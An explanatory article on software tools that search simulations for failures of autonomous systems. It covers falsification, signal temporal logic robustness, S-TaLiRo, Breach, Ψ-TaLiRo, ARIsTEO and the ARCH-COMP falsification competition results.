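# Commercial and academic tools for the safety validation of autonomous systems

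## What a safety validation tool does

Safety validation checks whether an autonomous system, such as a driverless car or an aircraft collision-avoidance system, behaves safely where it will operate. A safety validation tool is software that does part of this work by searching in simulation for conditions that make the system fail. Some tools also estimate how likely failure is. University groups give away several tools as research software, and companies sell others.

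Engineers use these tools because mature systems rarely fail. Road tests come late in development and put people at risk. Simulating random conditions avoids the danger, but failures are still rare. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulated highway scene where another vehicle cuts in. They added random errors to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. The truck never collided in 2,000 such runs, which took about 26 hours. They then let a learning algorithm choose the errors, and after 1,000 training runs it caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 further runs. This gave the engineers hundreds of failures to study, but 94.6% is not the truck's failure rate, because the algorithm picks errors that lead to collisions.

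### The testing loop

In this experiment, the truck's planner is the *system under test*, which is the autonomous system, or part of one, whose safety is being validated. The *simulator* is the program that computes how the system under test and its surroundings behave over time. A *disturbance* is anything in the surroundings that a tool may vary to provoke a failure. The Stanford AI Lab's introduction to the field lists sensor noise, the behavior of other road users and the weather as examples. A *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, for instance that the truck must never touch another vehicle.

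Most tools connect these parts in a loop. A search algorithm proposes a disturbance or, more often, a sequence with one disturbance for each time step. The simulator runs the system under test with this input and records what happens. A checking routine then scores how close the run came to violating the specification, and the search algorithm uses the score to choose its next proposal. The loop ends when the algorithm finds a *counterexample*, a run in which the system violates its specification, or when the computing budget runs out. Tools that estimate probabilities continue past the first counterexample because the estimate requires many.

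The search depends heavily on how the tool scores each run. As long as every run passes, a pass or fail result doesn't help the algorithm choose where to search next, but a distance does, because a miss of half a meter is closer to a failure than a miss of twenty. For collisions, the usual score is the smallest distance between the vehicles during the run. If the engineers have written the specification in a formal logic, the tool can compute the score from the formula, as a margin (the *robustness*) that is positive when the run satisfies the specification and negative when it violates it.

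Search algorithms differ in how they build a sequence of disturbances, and this determines what they need from the simulator. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) sorts them into four families. Optimization methods treat the whole sequence as one point in a search space. They need only a score for each complete run, but the space grows exponentially with the length of the run. With ten possible disturbances at each of 50 time steps, there are 10^50 sequences. Path-planning methods grow a tree of partial runs, so they usually need a simulator that can restart from a stored state or replay a run exactly. Reinforcement learning trains a rule that picks the next disturbance from the current state. It needs only a simulator that can reset and step forward, but it takes many runs and the training is sometimes brittle.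 Importance sampling draws dangerous cases more often than they occur and corrects for this when estimating the probability of failure.

The search tool and the simulator are separate, and are often different products. Warner and colleagues used Object Sim, a simulator from the company Applied Intuition, and ran their search algorithms as an outside program that exchanged messages with it. They did not have to change the truck's software. But a search tool inherits the errors of the simulator it drives. If the simulator models braking on a wet road incorrectly, even a thorough search will find collisions that could never happen and miss some that could.

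The loop is a form of testing and cannot provide proof, however long it runs. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026), a paper on searching for ship collisions, formally defines the difference between testing and verification. Testing checks that a model meets its requirement for a finite selection of parameters and inputs, while verification proves that it does so for all parameters and inputs. Verification can therefore establish that no failure exists, but it scales badly to large systems.

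Testing scales well, and one can calculate how much uncertainty it leaves. If 2,000 independent runs produce no failure, the probability of failure per run is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence, under the conditions the runs were drawn from. That bound still allows several failures for a truck that will meet thousands of merging vehicles. A commonly quoted target in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing, with the same confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure.

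### Three questions about failure

Corso and colleagues distinguish three analyses. Here x is a sequence of disturbances, f(x) is the run that the simulator produces from it, and ψ is the set of runs that satisfy the specification. The *disturbance model* p(x) is a probability distribution over disturbance sequences in real operation, which engineers build from recorded data or expert judgment.

*Falsification* is the search for any counterexample:

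find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

*Most-likely failure analysis* is the search for the counterexample with the highest probability under the disturbance model:

maximize p(x) subject to f(x) ∉ ψ

*Failure probability estimation* asks how often the system will fail:

P(failure) = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}], with x drawn from p

The indicator 1{...} equals 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise, so its expected value E is the long-run share of runs that fail.

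A small example shows how the three differ. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian whenever it takes at least 1 second to detect her. This detection delay, t, is the only disturbance, and it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2 seconds. Its density, p(t) = 5 exp(−5t), falls as t increases from zero.

A falsification tool may return any delay of 1 second or more, such as 1.2, 1.7 or 30 seconds, because every such delay is a counterexample and falsification doesn't use p. Most-likely failure analysis returns 1.0 second. The density falls as the delay grows, so the shortest delay that causes a collision is also the most probable one, about 33 times as probable as 1.7 seconds. The failure probability is the area under the density from 1 second upward, which is exp(−5), about 0.7%, or one encounter in 148.

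If a better sensor halves the mean delay to 0.1 seconds, the failure probability drops to exp(−10), or about one encounter in 22,000. The falsification tool can still return a delay of 1.7 seconds, and the most likely failure is still a delay of 1.0 second. A team that ran only those two analyses would not see that failures had become almost 150 times less likely.

Estimating the failure probability takes more runs, though. With the original sensor, random sampling needs 148 runs on average to find one collision, and about 15,000 to estimate the 0.7% with a standard error of a tenth of its value. With the better sensor, it needs about 2.2 million. The estimate also depends on the disturbance model. If long delays are more common than the exponential curve implies, the 0.7% is wrong, but the collision at 1.7 seconds is still a collision. Warner and colleagues avoid measuring a particular sensor's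 noise by letting p describe the largest errors that a sensor requirement would allow, so their failures apply to any truck whose sensors just meet the requirement.

Most-likely failure analysis is not guaranteed to find the most likely failure on a realistic problem. The example doesn't show this weakness because it has only one disturbance and an obvious maximum. To search for the maximum, a tool typically rewards danger until a run fails, and probability from then on. The failure it reports as most likely is best read as the most likely one it has found so far. Warner and colleagues compared adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most likely failure, with a method that samples a variety of failures. The collisions found by adaptive stress testing were much less likely, with an average log-probability of −2,870, against −1,491 for the other method.

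In principle, one analysis can serve all three purposes. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that a method that estimates the total probability of failure by mapping where failures occur also finds counterexamples, and can then select the most likely of them.

### Who wants which answer

A developer looking for bugs can use the run at 1.7 seconds. She can replay it, see where the software lost track of the pedestrian, and fix the fault. If the cause is a programming error, the probability of the delay matters little.

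The 1.0-second limit is more useful to a designer who must decide what to improve. The detection system's delay has to stay below it, and the designer can focus on delays just past it, where most of the collisions will occur. A counterexample alone is a weak guide for city driving. As Anthony Corso said in Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), "you can always find some pathological situation that's going to cause a crash."

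The 0.7% is the useful answer for a regulator, who has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A car that met one such pedestrian a day would hit someone about every five months. Rules differ in how directly they call for such a number. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, has a section on calculating the average probability of failure per flight hour. The European Commission's rules for fully automated vehicles require the manufacturer to define its own acceptance criteria and evaluate the residual risk against them.

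In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for driverless systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and that their virtual test tools meet strict credibility criteria. According to a record of the March 2026 session, published on the vehicle regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely less on strict pass/fail criteria than on monitoring in service and on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Under rules like these, a failure probability is one of several pieces of evidence, which can also include a record of counterexamples that the developers found and fixed.

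### What the tool can see

*Black-box* testing uses only the inputs and outputs of the system under test. *White-box* testing also uses its internal structure, such as source code or equations. In the pedestrian example, a black-box tool has to try different delays and check for collisions, while a white-box tool could calculate the 1-second limit from the braking equations. *Gray-box* methods use partial knowledge of the internal structure, such as which component is a neural network.

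White-box methods can produce proofs, but Corso and colleagues note that networks with millions of parameters are generally too large for them, and modern driving software contains such networks. Protecting intellectual property is another reason to treat a system as a black box. Sitorus and colleagues work with ship models from different suppliers, who can hide their algorithms by supplying compiled code. The team's search algorithm receives only part of the simulation's state, so they gave it a memory of earlier observations.

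The simulator can also be a black box. The Stanford AI Lab describes a search for failures of an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which the researchers could not see the simulator's state and could influence it only by setting the seed of its random number generator. So an engineer who reads that a tool is "black-box" should still check what it requires of the simulator.

Besides the three analyses, many tools measure *coverage*, which is how much of the code, model or scenario space a set of tests has exercised. A *scenario* is a description of a traffic or flight situation with parameters that can vary. Coverage helps a team decide when to stop testing. One coverage measure is dispersion, the radius of the largest untested region. If a tester has tried detection delays of 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2 seconds, the largest gap is between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. Its center is 0.5 seconds from the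 nearest test, so the dispersion is 0.5 seconds. Adding a test at 1.0 second would reduce the dispersion to 0.25 seconds.

High coverage does not show whether risk is low or high. Tests spread evenly between 0 and 2 seconds would end in a collision half the time, although the real share is 0.7%. Corso and colleagues discuss a further problem with measuring coverage of a simulator's states. Many states that are possible on paper may be unreachable under any disturbance, so coverage can stall far below 100%. One remedy is to stop testing when further tests barely raise coverage.

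### Nine tools in 2021

Corso and colleagues also listed nine existing tools. Six were academic (S-TaLiRo, Breach, RRT-Rex, FalStar, falsify and the AST Toolbox) and three were commercial (Reactis, TestWeaver and TrustworthySearch API). All nine did falsification. Only the AST Toolbox also did most-likely failure analysis, and only TrustworthySearch API also did failure probability estimation. RRT-Rex and falsify had no public release at the time, although Stanford HAI described all nine as available a few months later.

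That count is out of date, but Sitorus and colleagues still used the division into three analyses in November 2026. The cases that follow include most of the nine tools and several that the survey left out, among them Scenic, VerifAI, Simulink Design Verifier and Foretellix's products.

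## S-TaLiRo and Breach: searching for violations of a formal requirement

S-TaLiRo and Breach are the two best-known academic toolboxes for falsification. Both run in MATLAB, MathWorks' technical computing software. They mainly test models in Simulink, a MATLAB add-on in which engineers draw a control system as a diagram of connected blocks. The user supplies a model, a requirement and a range for each input, and the toolbox searches for inputs that make the model violate the requirement.

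A car with an automatic transmission shows how the search works. It is the running example in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026), although that paper uses a language model to search. The Simulink model takes two inputs, the throttle (0 to 100) and the brake (0 to 325), and outputs the car's speed, the engine speed and the selected gear. Each simulation starts with the car at rest and lasts 50 seconds. The requirement is that the car's speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds.

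### Turning the requirement into a score

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a formal language for requirements on signals over time. In STL, the speed limit becomes:

always[0,20] (speed ≤ 120)

The brackets contain the time window in seconds. S-TaLiRo's original input language, metric temporal logic, has the same kind of time-bounded operators, and the difference between the two logics doesn't matter for a requirement like this one.

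STL builds every formula from *atoms*, which are simple comparisons such as speed ≤ 120. The robustness of a formula follows from the robustness of its parts. Writing ρ(A, t) for the robustness of formula A at time t, the main rules are:

- Atom: ρ(h ≥ 0, t) = h(t). The speed limit is the atom 120 − speed ≥ 0, so its robustness at any moment is 120 − speed.
- And: ρ(A and B, t) = min(ρ(A, t), ρ(B, t)). The part closer to violation sets the score.
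- Always: ρ(always[a,b] A, t) is the lowest value of ρ(A, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b. The worst moment in the window sets the score.
- Eventually: ρ(eventually[a,b] A, t) is the highest value of ρ(A, t′) in the same window. The best moment sets the score.

"Not A" reverses the sign of the robustness of A, and "A or B" takes the larger of the two values.

For the car, these rules give a robustness of 120 minus the top speed in the first 20 seconds. A run that peaks at 119.6 in that time has a robustness of about +0.4 and passes, while a run that peaks at 120.2 has a robustness of about −0.2 and is a counterexample.

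The rules also handle requirements with several parts. Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never be both less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. The robustness at each moment is the larger of two margins, the horizontal distance minus 500 and the vertical distance minus 100. Two aircraft that are 400 feet apart horizontally and 250 feet apart vertically score max(−100, 150) = 150, which is positive because the vertical gap alone satisfies the requirement. "Always" then takes the lowest score of the flight.

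### Reducing signals to a few numbers

A throttle signal has a value at every instant, which is far too many values for an optimizer to choose. At a time step of 0.01 seconds, 50 seconds of throttle and brake would take about 10,000 numbers. Users of these tools therefore describe each input signal by a range, a number of *control points* and a rule for filling in the values between them.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake, spread evenly from 0 to 50 seconds. The throttle points are about 8.3 seconds apart and the brake points 25 seconds apart. A smooth curve connects the points for each input. Each test is then a list of ten numbers, and falsification searches for the list that gives the lowest robustness.

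In the run that peaks at 119.6 in the first 20 seconds, the throttle is fully open at the first three points and closed at the other four, with no braking. The throttle starts to close after 16.7 seconds and reaches zero at 25, so the car loses a little acceleration just before the 20-second mark. It passes 120 shortly afterwards, when the requirement no longer applies. Full throttle at all seven points produces the peak of 120.2 and violates the requirement.

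The choice of control points limits what the search can find. With brake points 25 seconds apart, no test can contain a two-second tap on the brakes. More points would allow it, but each one adds a dimension to the search. The filling rule also matters, because a real input may be unable to jump or may change only in steps. Choosing these settings and writing the formula both require knowledge of the system, and *Simulation-based Testing of Simulink Models with Test Sequence and Test Assessment Blocks* (2022) describes the two tasks together as time-consuming and error-prone.

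### Minimizing the robustness

The search uses the usual testing loop. The optimizer proposes ten numbers, the tool turns them into throttle and brake signals for the Simulink model, and a monitor returns the robustness of the run.

The optimizer works only with the ten numbers and the score, so it has to find by trial that opening the throttle makes a car go faster. It also wastes some effort varying the last two throttle points, at about 42 and 50 seconds, which can't affect the first 20 seconds.

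Standard optimization methods follow the slope of a function downhill. They work poorly on robustness, because the nested minimums and maximums put kinks in it and it can have many separate valleys. The toolboxes therefore mostly use methods that need no slope. Simulated annealing, a typical example, changes the current input slightly and keeps the change if the robustness falls. It sometimes also keeps a change that raises the robustness, which lets it climb out of a shallow valley, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

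In *S-TaLiRo*, Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues (2011) demonstrated the loop on a benchmark problem, a heating system with ten rooms and four heaters. The search chose a starting temperature between 17 and 18 degrees for each room and four control points for one input signal, 14 numbers in all. Each room had a minimum temperature between 13 and 14.5 degrees. S-TaLiRo found a run that violated the requirement, with a robustness of −0.429. Researchers have also run the tool on much larger models, including a detailed engine model of industrial size in *Benchmarks for Temporal Logic Requirements*. Breach also has industrial users, especially car makers.

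### How the two toolboxes differ

In 2011, Breach could compute robustness but could not yet falsify arbitrary Simulink models. Annapureddy and colleagues pointed this out when they released S-TaLiRo to fill that gap. Breach has since added falsification, and the two tools now overlap heavily.

S-TaLiRo remains the more specialized of the two tools. The user runs it from the MATLAB command line with the name of the model, the starting conditions, the input ranges and the formula. The model needs no changes as long as it receives its inputs through Simulink's standard input ports. The first version had two optimizers, Monte Carlo sampling and ant colony optimization. By 2017, its entry in CPS-VO's *Verification Tool Library* also listed simulated annealing, genetic algorithms and the cross-entropy method.

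Breach covers more of the work around the search. According to Verimag, the French laboratory that hosts its home page, Breach can check recorded data against an STL formula without running a simulation. A team could therefore apply the same formula to simulated and test-track drives. Breach can also sweep through parameter values, let the user browse the results, and run falsification with a choice of optimizers. Installing it takes a little more work, because the user needs a C or C++ compiler. The README in *jchen-cs/breach*, a copy of the Breach code on GitHub, explains the steps and points to demonstration scripts.

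Both toolboxes are free but depend on MATLAB, which is commercial software. They depend less on Simulink, since S-TaLiRo also accepts models written as MATLAB functions and Breach can work with other simulators. For engineers who need only monitoring, Verimag's *Breach* page lists STLRom, a separate C++ library, callable from Python, that computes robustness while a signal is still arriving.

Four entrants in the 2026 edition of ARCH-COMP, the annual competition for falsification tools, rely on S-TaLiRo or Breach, though neither toolbox entered under its own name. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) lists ARIsTEO and ATheNA as relying on S-TaLiRo, and ForeSee and FlexiFal as relying on Breach. CPS-VO's *S-TaLiRo* entry gives an Arizona State University page as the toolbox's official download site. Breach's home page sends users to GitHub.

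### Ψ-TaLiRo, the Python version

Robotics researchers increasingly write their software in Python, and connecting it to MATLAB is slow and awkward. Thibeault, Anderson and colleagues (2021) therefore rebuilt the structure of S-TaLiRo as a Python package, Ψ-TaLiRo, described in *PSY-TaLiRo*. The system under test is a Python function that takes starting values and input signals, returns a trace, and can call almost any other program. The team connected the package to PX4, autopilot software for small drones, and tested requirements such as staying out of exclusion zones during a mission.

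Ψ-TaLiRo can still test Simulink models, but the function then has to call MATLAB, so the user needs MATLAB. Passing data between the two programs slows every run. Thibeault and colleagues also warn that an unhandled error in a single simulation stops the whole test.

The package separates the model, the requirement, the optimizer and the test settings, so a user can replace one without changing the others. According to Ψ-TaLiRo's reference pages, the optimizer produces a plain list of numbers, and the package splits it into starting values and control points for each signal. A researcher with a new search algorithm has to write only the part that proposes numbers. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues added their language model to Ψ-TaLiRo in this way. PyPI's *Ψ-TaLiRo* download page for version 2.0.0 lists only two built-in optimizers, uniform random sampling and dual annealing (a variant of simulated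 annealing). In 2021, unlike S-TaLiRo, the package couldn't estimate how far a limit in the requirement can move before the system violates the requirement, and its optimizers couldn't shift the times of the control points.

The Ψ-TaLiRo documentation includes a complete test of a thermostat that should keep a room between 18 and 22 degrees. The model, the requirement and the settings take a few dozen lines, and the optimizer tries 100 starting temperatures. The printed code has a bug that prevents the thermostat from turning the heater off once it is on. From every starting temperature in the range, the room passes 22 degrees within three seconds and ends the ten-second simulation above 36, so the first test would expose the fault with any optimizer. The printed requirement is also missing a parenthesis, which the user must add before the example will run.

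Khandait and colleagues describe *Ψ-TaLiRo* as GPL-licensed, while Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues say its license is BSD 3-Clause. The difference matters to companies because anyone who distributes software built on GPL code must also release the source code, and BSD has no such condition. The package's metadata on Libraries.io lists BSD 3-Clause for version 1.0.0. PyPI shows no license for version 2.0.0, so a company should read the license file in that release before building on it. The project has also moved from GitLab, where Thibeault and colleagues linked to it in 2021, to GitHub, where the 2026 competition report links to it.

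### Signals that hide each other

Robustness compares margins even when their units are unrelated. Under another ARCH-COMP requirement for the same car, if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. A run violates this only if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for the full 30 seconds and the car reaches 35 within the first 4. The robustness score is the larger of two margins. One is the engine's peak rpm minus 3,000, and the other is 35 minus the car's peak speed in the first 4 seconds.

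Suppose a run peaks at 3,400 rpm and a speed of 30. The two numbers are 400 and 5, so the robustness is 400. If the next input raises the speed to 34 at the same engine peak, the car is much closer to breaking its speed limit, but the robustness is still 400. The car's speed doesn't affect the score until the engine's peak falls almost to 3,000 rpm. Until then, the optimizer can lower the score only by lowering that peak, so it will probably favor inputs that drive the car gently, which takes the speed further from 35.

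One remedy is to rescale all signals to a common range. Corso and colleagues note that this requires the range of each signal, which engineers may not know in advance.

ForeSee, a tool built on Breach, instead avoids the comparison by scoring one chosen part of the requirement as a number and checking the other parts only as true or false. In the example, it could score the car's speed and check whether the engine stayed below 3,000 rpm. Some choices guide the search better than others, and ForeSee learns which by Monte Carlo tree search. It treats the requirement as a tree of sub-formulas, picks a path through the tree and runs a brief optimization on the sub-formula at the end. It uses the results to decide which paths get more simulations.

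ForeSee's only optimizer is CMA-ES, which samples candidate inputs and gradually shifts and reshapes its sampling distribution toward the best of them. ForeSee's developers report that CMA-ES outperformed the alternatives. Khandait and colleagues list the tool as publicly available under version 3 of the GPL. ForeSee's special scoring can help only when a requirement combines several conditions. The 120 speed limit has one condition on one signal, so no other condition can mask it.

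### Simulations that take hours

The search loop relies on running hundreds or thousands of simulations, and some models are far too slow for that. *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (Menghi, Nejati and colleagues, 2019) uses a satellite model from the company LuxSpace that takes about 84 minutes to simulate 24 hours in orbit, so a thousand simulations would take about two months.

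ARIsTEO adds a *surrogate model* to S-TaLiRo, a fast approximation of the simulator learned from its runs. ARIsTEO first runs the simulator once and fits the surrogate to the recorded inputs and outputs. S-TaLiRo then searches the surrogate, where each test takes very little computing time. When it finds a violation, ARIsTEO repeats that test on the simulator. If the simulator also shows a violation, the search ends. If it doesn't, ARIsTEO adds the new run to its data, refits the surrogate and searches again.

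One run is enough to start with because the satellite model records its signals about 32 times per second, which yields nearly 2.8 million samples over the simulated day. The surrogates can be as simple as a formula that predicts the next output from a weighted sum of recent inputs and outputs.

In the satellite study, the search controlled the temperatures at four components, including the gyroscope and the reaction wheel. Each temperature signal had 16 control points, so a test consisted of 64 numbers. The main requirement was that the satellite's orientation stay within 2 degrees of its target for all 24 hours. LuxSpace also supplied two variants of this requirement, whose violation would signal more critical problems, and a second, narrower set of temperature ranges. ARIsTEO found a violation for every combination of requirement and range. Finding each violation took about four hours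 and one pass through the loop, with one real simulation to train the surrogate and another to confirm the failure.

S-TaLiRo without a surrogate ran for the same four hours on the two more critical requirements and found no violations. Four hours is enough for only two or three simulations of the satellite, so the result shows that a direct search is impractical for such a model, but it is weak evidence about S-TaLiRo as a search method. The team ran each tool only twice per combination, on one satellite.

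For a statistical comparison, Menghi and colleagues used five small models that simulate quickly, because they estimated that the same experiments on the satellite would take around 50 years. They limited each tool to the number of passes it could complete in the same amount of time on a slow model. ARIsTEO found a violation in about 48% of its runs and S-TaLiRo in about 24%, so the surrogate doubled the success rate. Menghi and colleagues report this as 24% more violations, but the figure is a difference in percentage points. Most of the gain came from one automotive model, where ARIsTEO succeeded in 95% of runs and S-TaLiRo in 8%. On two models of a home heating system, the surrogate made no real difference. Menghi and colleagues suggest that these were harder to approximate because they have more outputs and shorter simulations.

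ARIsTEO can't raise a false alarm about the simulated system, since it confirms every counterexample on the real model. It can still miss failures if an inaccurate surrogate steers the search away from them. The user also has to choose the type of surrogate in advance, and the team tried 35 configurations before settling on one. The tool is available under the GPL.

### When the search finds nothing

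If S-TaLiRo runs out of time, it returns the run with the lowest robustness it found. This can help the engineer see where the system came closest to failing, but it doesn't show that the system is safe. The search may have missed a violation, or the violation may need an input that the control points can't express. The lowest robustness found is also not a safety margin. In the transmission example, a search that stopped at the near miss would report +0.4, even though one more adjustment of the throttle would have given a lower value.

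The result doesn't put an upper bound on the probability of failure either. The bound from a series of failure-free random runs doesn't apply, because the optimizer chooses each test based on the previous ones. Part-X, an optimizer available for Ψ-TaLiRo, is an exception because it assigns probabilities to the presence or absence of violations.

A search can find no violation even when the system can violate the requirement. In the results of Khandait and colleagues, ARIsTEO and Ψ-TaLiRo were each run ten times on the 120 speed limit, with up to 1,500 simulations per run. Neither found a violation, although holding the throttle fully open breaks the limit. That input exceeds it by only 0.2, so the failing inputs probably make up a tiny part of the search space. If the first four throttle points all had to be above 99, for example, a random test would meet that condition on average once in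 100 million tries. With ten control points, there are only 1,024 ways to set each one to its minimum or maximum, so trying them all before starting the optimizer would have found the violation within the same budget.

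## The ARCH-COMP competition: how research tools compare on the same problems

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition for software that tests or verifies control systems. Its falsification category, which began in 2017, is the main public comparison of falsification tools. The tools are tested on a common set of problems, whereas developers usually choose their own.

Eight tools took part in 2026. ARIsTEO, ATheNA, FalCAuN, FlexiFal, ForeSee and Ψ-TaLiRo had taken part before, while CRLFal and GLLMPro were new. FReaK, the strongest entrant of 2025, did not compete.

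### Rules and test problems

Each tool gets an executable model and a requirement in temporal logic. The models include the automatic transmission from the previous section, a fuel controller for a car engine, a neural network that positions a levitating magnet, the ground-collision avoidance system of an F-16, a steam condenser and a pacemaker. In another model, five cars drive in a line and the tool controls only the first. The competition added five synthetic models in 2025.

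The organizers want problems that are hard but solvable. Khandait, Formica and colleagues (2024) explain in *ARCH-COMP 2024 Category Report* that they set the limits for the fuel controller so that violations are feasible but reasonably hard to find. The competition therefore mostly measures how fast a tool finds a failure that exists, whereas an engineer with a new system doesn't know whether there is one.

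Most search algorithms involve chance, so each team runs its tool ten times per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per run. The results list the number of successful runs and the mean number of simulations in those runs. Because the mean excludes failed runs, a tool can have a lower mean than another and still succeed less often. On one requirement for the five cars, ATheNA succeeded in three runs with a mean of 47 simulations, while uniform random sampling succeeded in six with a mean of 397.

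Most problems have two versions. In the free version, each team decides how its input signals may vary over time. In the fixed version, every tool uses signals that stay constant between set times, such as five-second steps for the transmission. The choice of version can change a problem's difficulty a lot. For example, one requirement is that the car must stay in first gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Random sampling found a violation in one of ten runs of the free version and in all ten runs of the fixed version, where it needed about 20 simulations on average. The 2026 figures below are for the fixed version unless otherwise noted.

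The simulation budgets also differ, despite the common limit. CRLFal used at most 100 simulations per run. Ψ-TaLiRo's main entry, a Bayesian optimizer called ConBO-LS, split a single budget of 1,500 simulations among all of a model's requirements, which number ten for the transmission model. Ψ-TaLiRo's results are also a year old, since its team submitted no new ones for 2026.

### Checking the counterexamples

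The teams run their tools on their own machines and submit the inputs they found. The organizers then use separate software to check that each input stays within the allowed range and has the reported effect, and that the reported robustness agrees with the verdict.

The *ARCH-COMP 2020 Category Report* described a clear improvement on some benchmarks. In the *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*, Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2021) independently validated the competition's results for the first time and found configuration errors and computational discrepancies. The organizers have seen no sign of cheating.

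Some disagreements come from the checking itself. For one fuel-control requirement, the throttle had to stay below 61.2 degrees. ARIsTEO's inputs met this limit so narrowly that they were rounded to exactly 61.2 in the export file, and the checker rejected them. FalCAuN checks signals only at separate points in time, so it can report a violation where the full signal satisfies the requirement between two points. The checker doesn't yet cover the F-16 or the synthetic models.

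A confirmed counterexample is solid evidence that the tool found a failure. The organizers do not check the number of simulations, however, so readers must rely on the team's own records for how quickly the tool found it.

### Comparison with random sampling

The table shows some of the 2026 results that Khandait and colleagues report. Each cell gives the number of successful runs out of ten, with the mean number of simulations in those runs in parentheses. A dash means there is no result. FalCAuN is missing because it doesn't support the fixed version.

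| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | CRLFal | FlexiFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo (ConBO-LS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission: stay in third gear for 2.5 s after shifting into it | 10 (1.5) | 10 (1.7) | 10 (13) | 10 (13) | 10 (75) | 10 (1.3) | 10 (1.7) | 10 (4.1) |
| Transmission: engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 10 (19) | 10 (22) | 10 (83) | 10 (21) | 10 (64) | 7 (52) | 10 (1) | 10 (14) |
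| Transmission: if engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, speed below 50 for 8 s | 10 (472) | 4 (982) | 9 (294) | 10 (53) | 10 (265) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) | 6 (782) |
| Pacemaker: 8 to 15 paces in 10 s | 6 (576) | 7 (784) | 10 (130) | – | – | 0 | 10 (4.8) | 10 (201) |
| Transmission: speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | – | 8 (473) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,132) |
| Five cars: gap between the last two regularly reaches 8 and stays there for 5 s | 0 | 0 | 1 (557) | 8 (44) | – | 8 (523) | – | 1 (1,387) |
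| Steam condenser: pressure between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 s | – | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0 | – | 0 |

Random sampling finds a violation of the third-gear requirement almost immediately, so success there doesn't show that a search method is good. Even on harder problems, guided search can do worse than random sampling. On the requirement that combines engine speed and car speed, random sampling succeeded in all ten runs, while ARIsTEO succeeded in four and ConBO-LS in six, probably because the larger engine speed values mask the car speed in the robustness score. ForeSee, which was designed for this problem, succeeded every time and needed about half as many simulations as random sampling. But on the pacemaker, ForeSee never found a violation, while random sampling succeeded in six runs.

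The tools differ more clearly on the 120 speed limit. Random sampling found no violation in 15,000 simulations, which suggests that fewer than about 0.02% of the possible inputs violate the limit. CRLFal and GLLMPro found a violation in every run. Results also depend on which optimizer a tool uses. In the free version, Ψ-TaLiRo never broke the limit with ConBO-LS, but with its other optimizer, Part-X, it did so in all ten runs, after 35 simulations on average.

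In 2026, no tool that tried the steam condenser problem or the synthetic model SB2 found a violation. The steam condenser's requirement can be violated, since FReaK did so in all ten runs of the free version in 2025, using 45 simulations on average. For SB2, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) also reports no success, so the results from the two years don't show whether a violation exists.

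### How the search methods differ

Like ARIsTEO, FReaK searches a surrogate model and checks the result on the real simulator. It transforms the recorded signals so that a linear model can describe how they change, then calculates which states that model can reach. Because the model is linear, FReaK can solve for the run with the lowest robustness, while other tools have to search for it by trial. In the free version of the 2025 competition, FReaK needed the fewest simulations of any tool on 20 of the 21 requirements for the transmission, magnet, car, F-16 and condenser models. Random sampling beat all the tools on the other requirement, a complicated rule about the gaps between the five cars.

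FalCAuN, which Waga (2020) introduced in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, learns a machine with a finite number of states that approximates the system. It allows only a few input values, such as a throttle of 0, 50 or 100 every two seconds. A program called a model checker then exhaustively searches the machine's possible behaviors for a violation. FalCAuN can reuse the learned machine for several requirements on the same model, which reduces the number of simulations needed. However, it can't handle requirements about very short intervals.

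FlexiFal's 2026 entry fits a decision tree that predicts robustness from the input values. Each leaf covers a range of values for each input, so the tool can draw its next tests from a leaf whose prediction is negative or closest to negative. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) also offer a neural network in place of the tree, which lets the tool use existing algorithms for fooling neural networks. They note that the network takes much more computing to build.

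CRLFal uses reinforcement learning, and its reward after each step depends on how much the system's current behavior contributes to a violation. Most other tools use only the score of the complete simulation. CRLFal had the most consistent record among the 2026 entrants on the transmission and five-car models. It succeeded in every run on 15 of 16 requirements and in eight runs on the other, all within its limit of 100 simulations.

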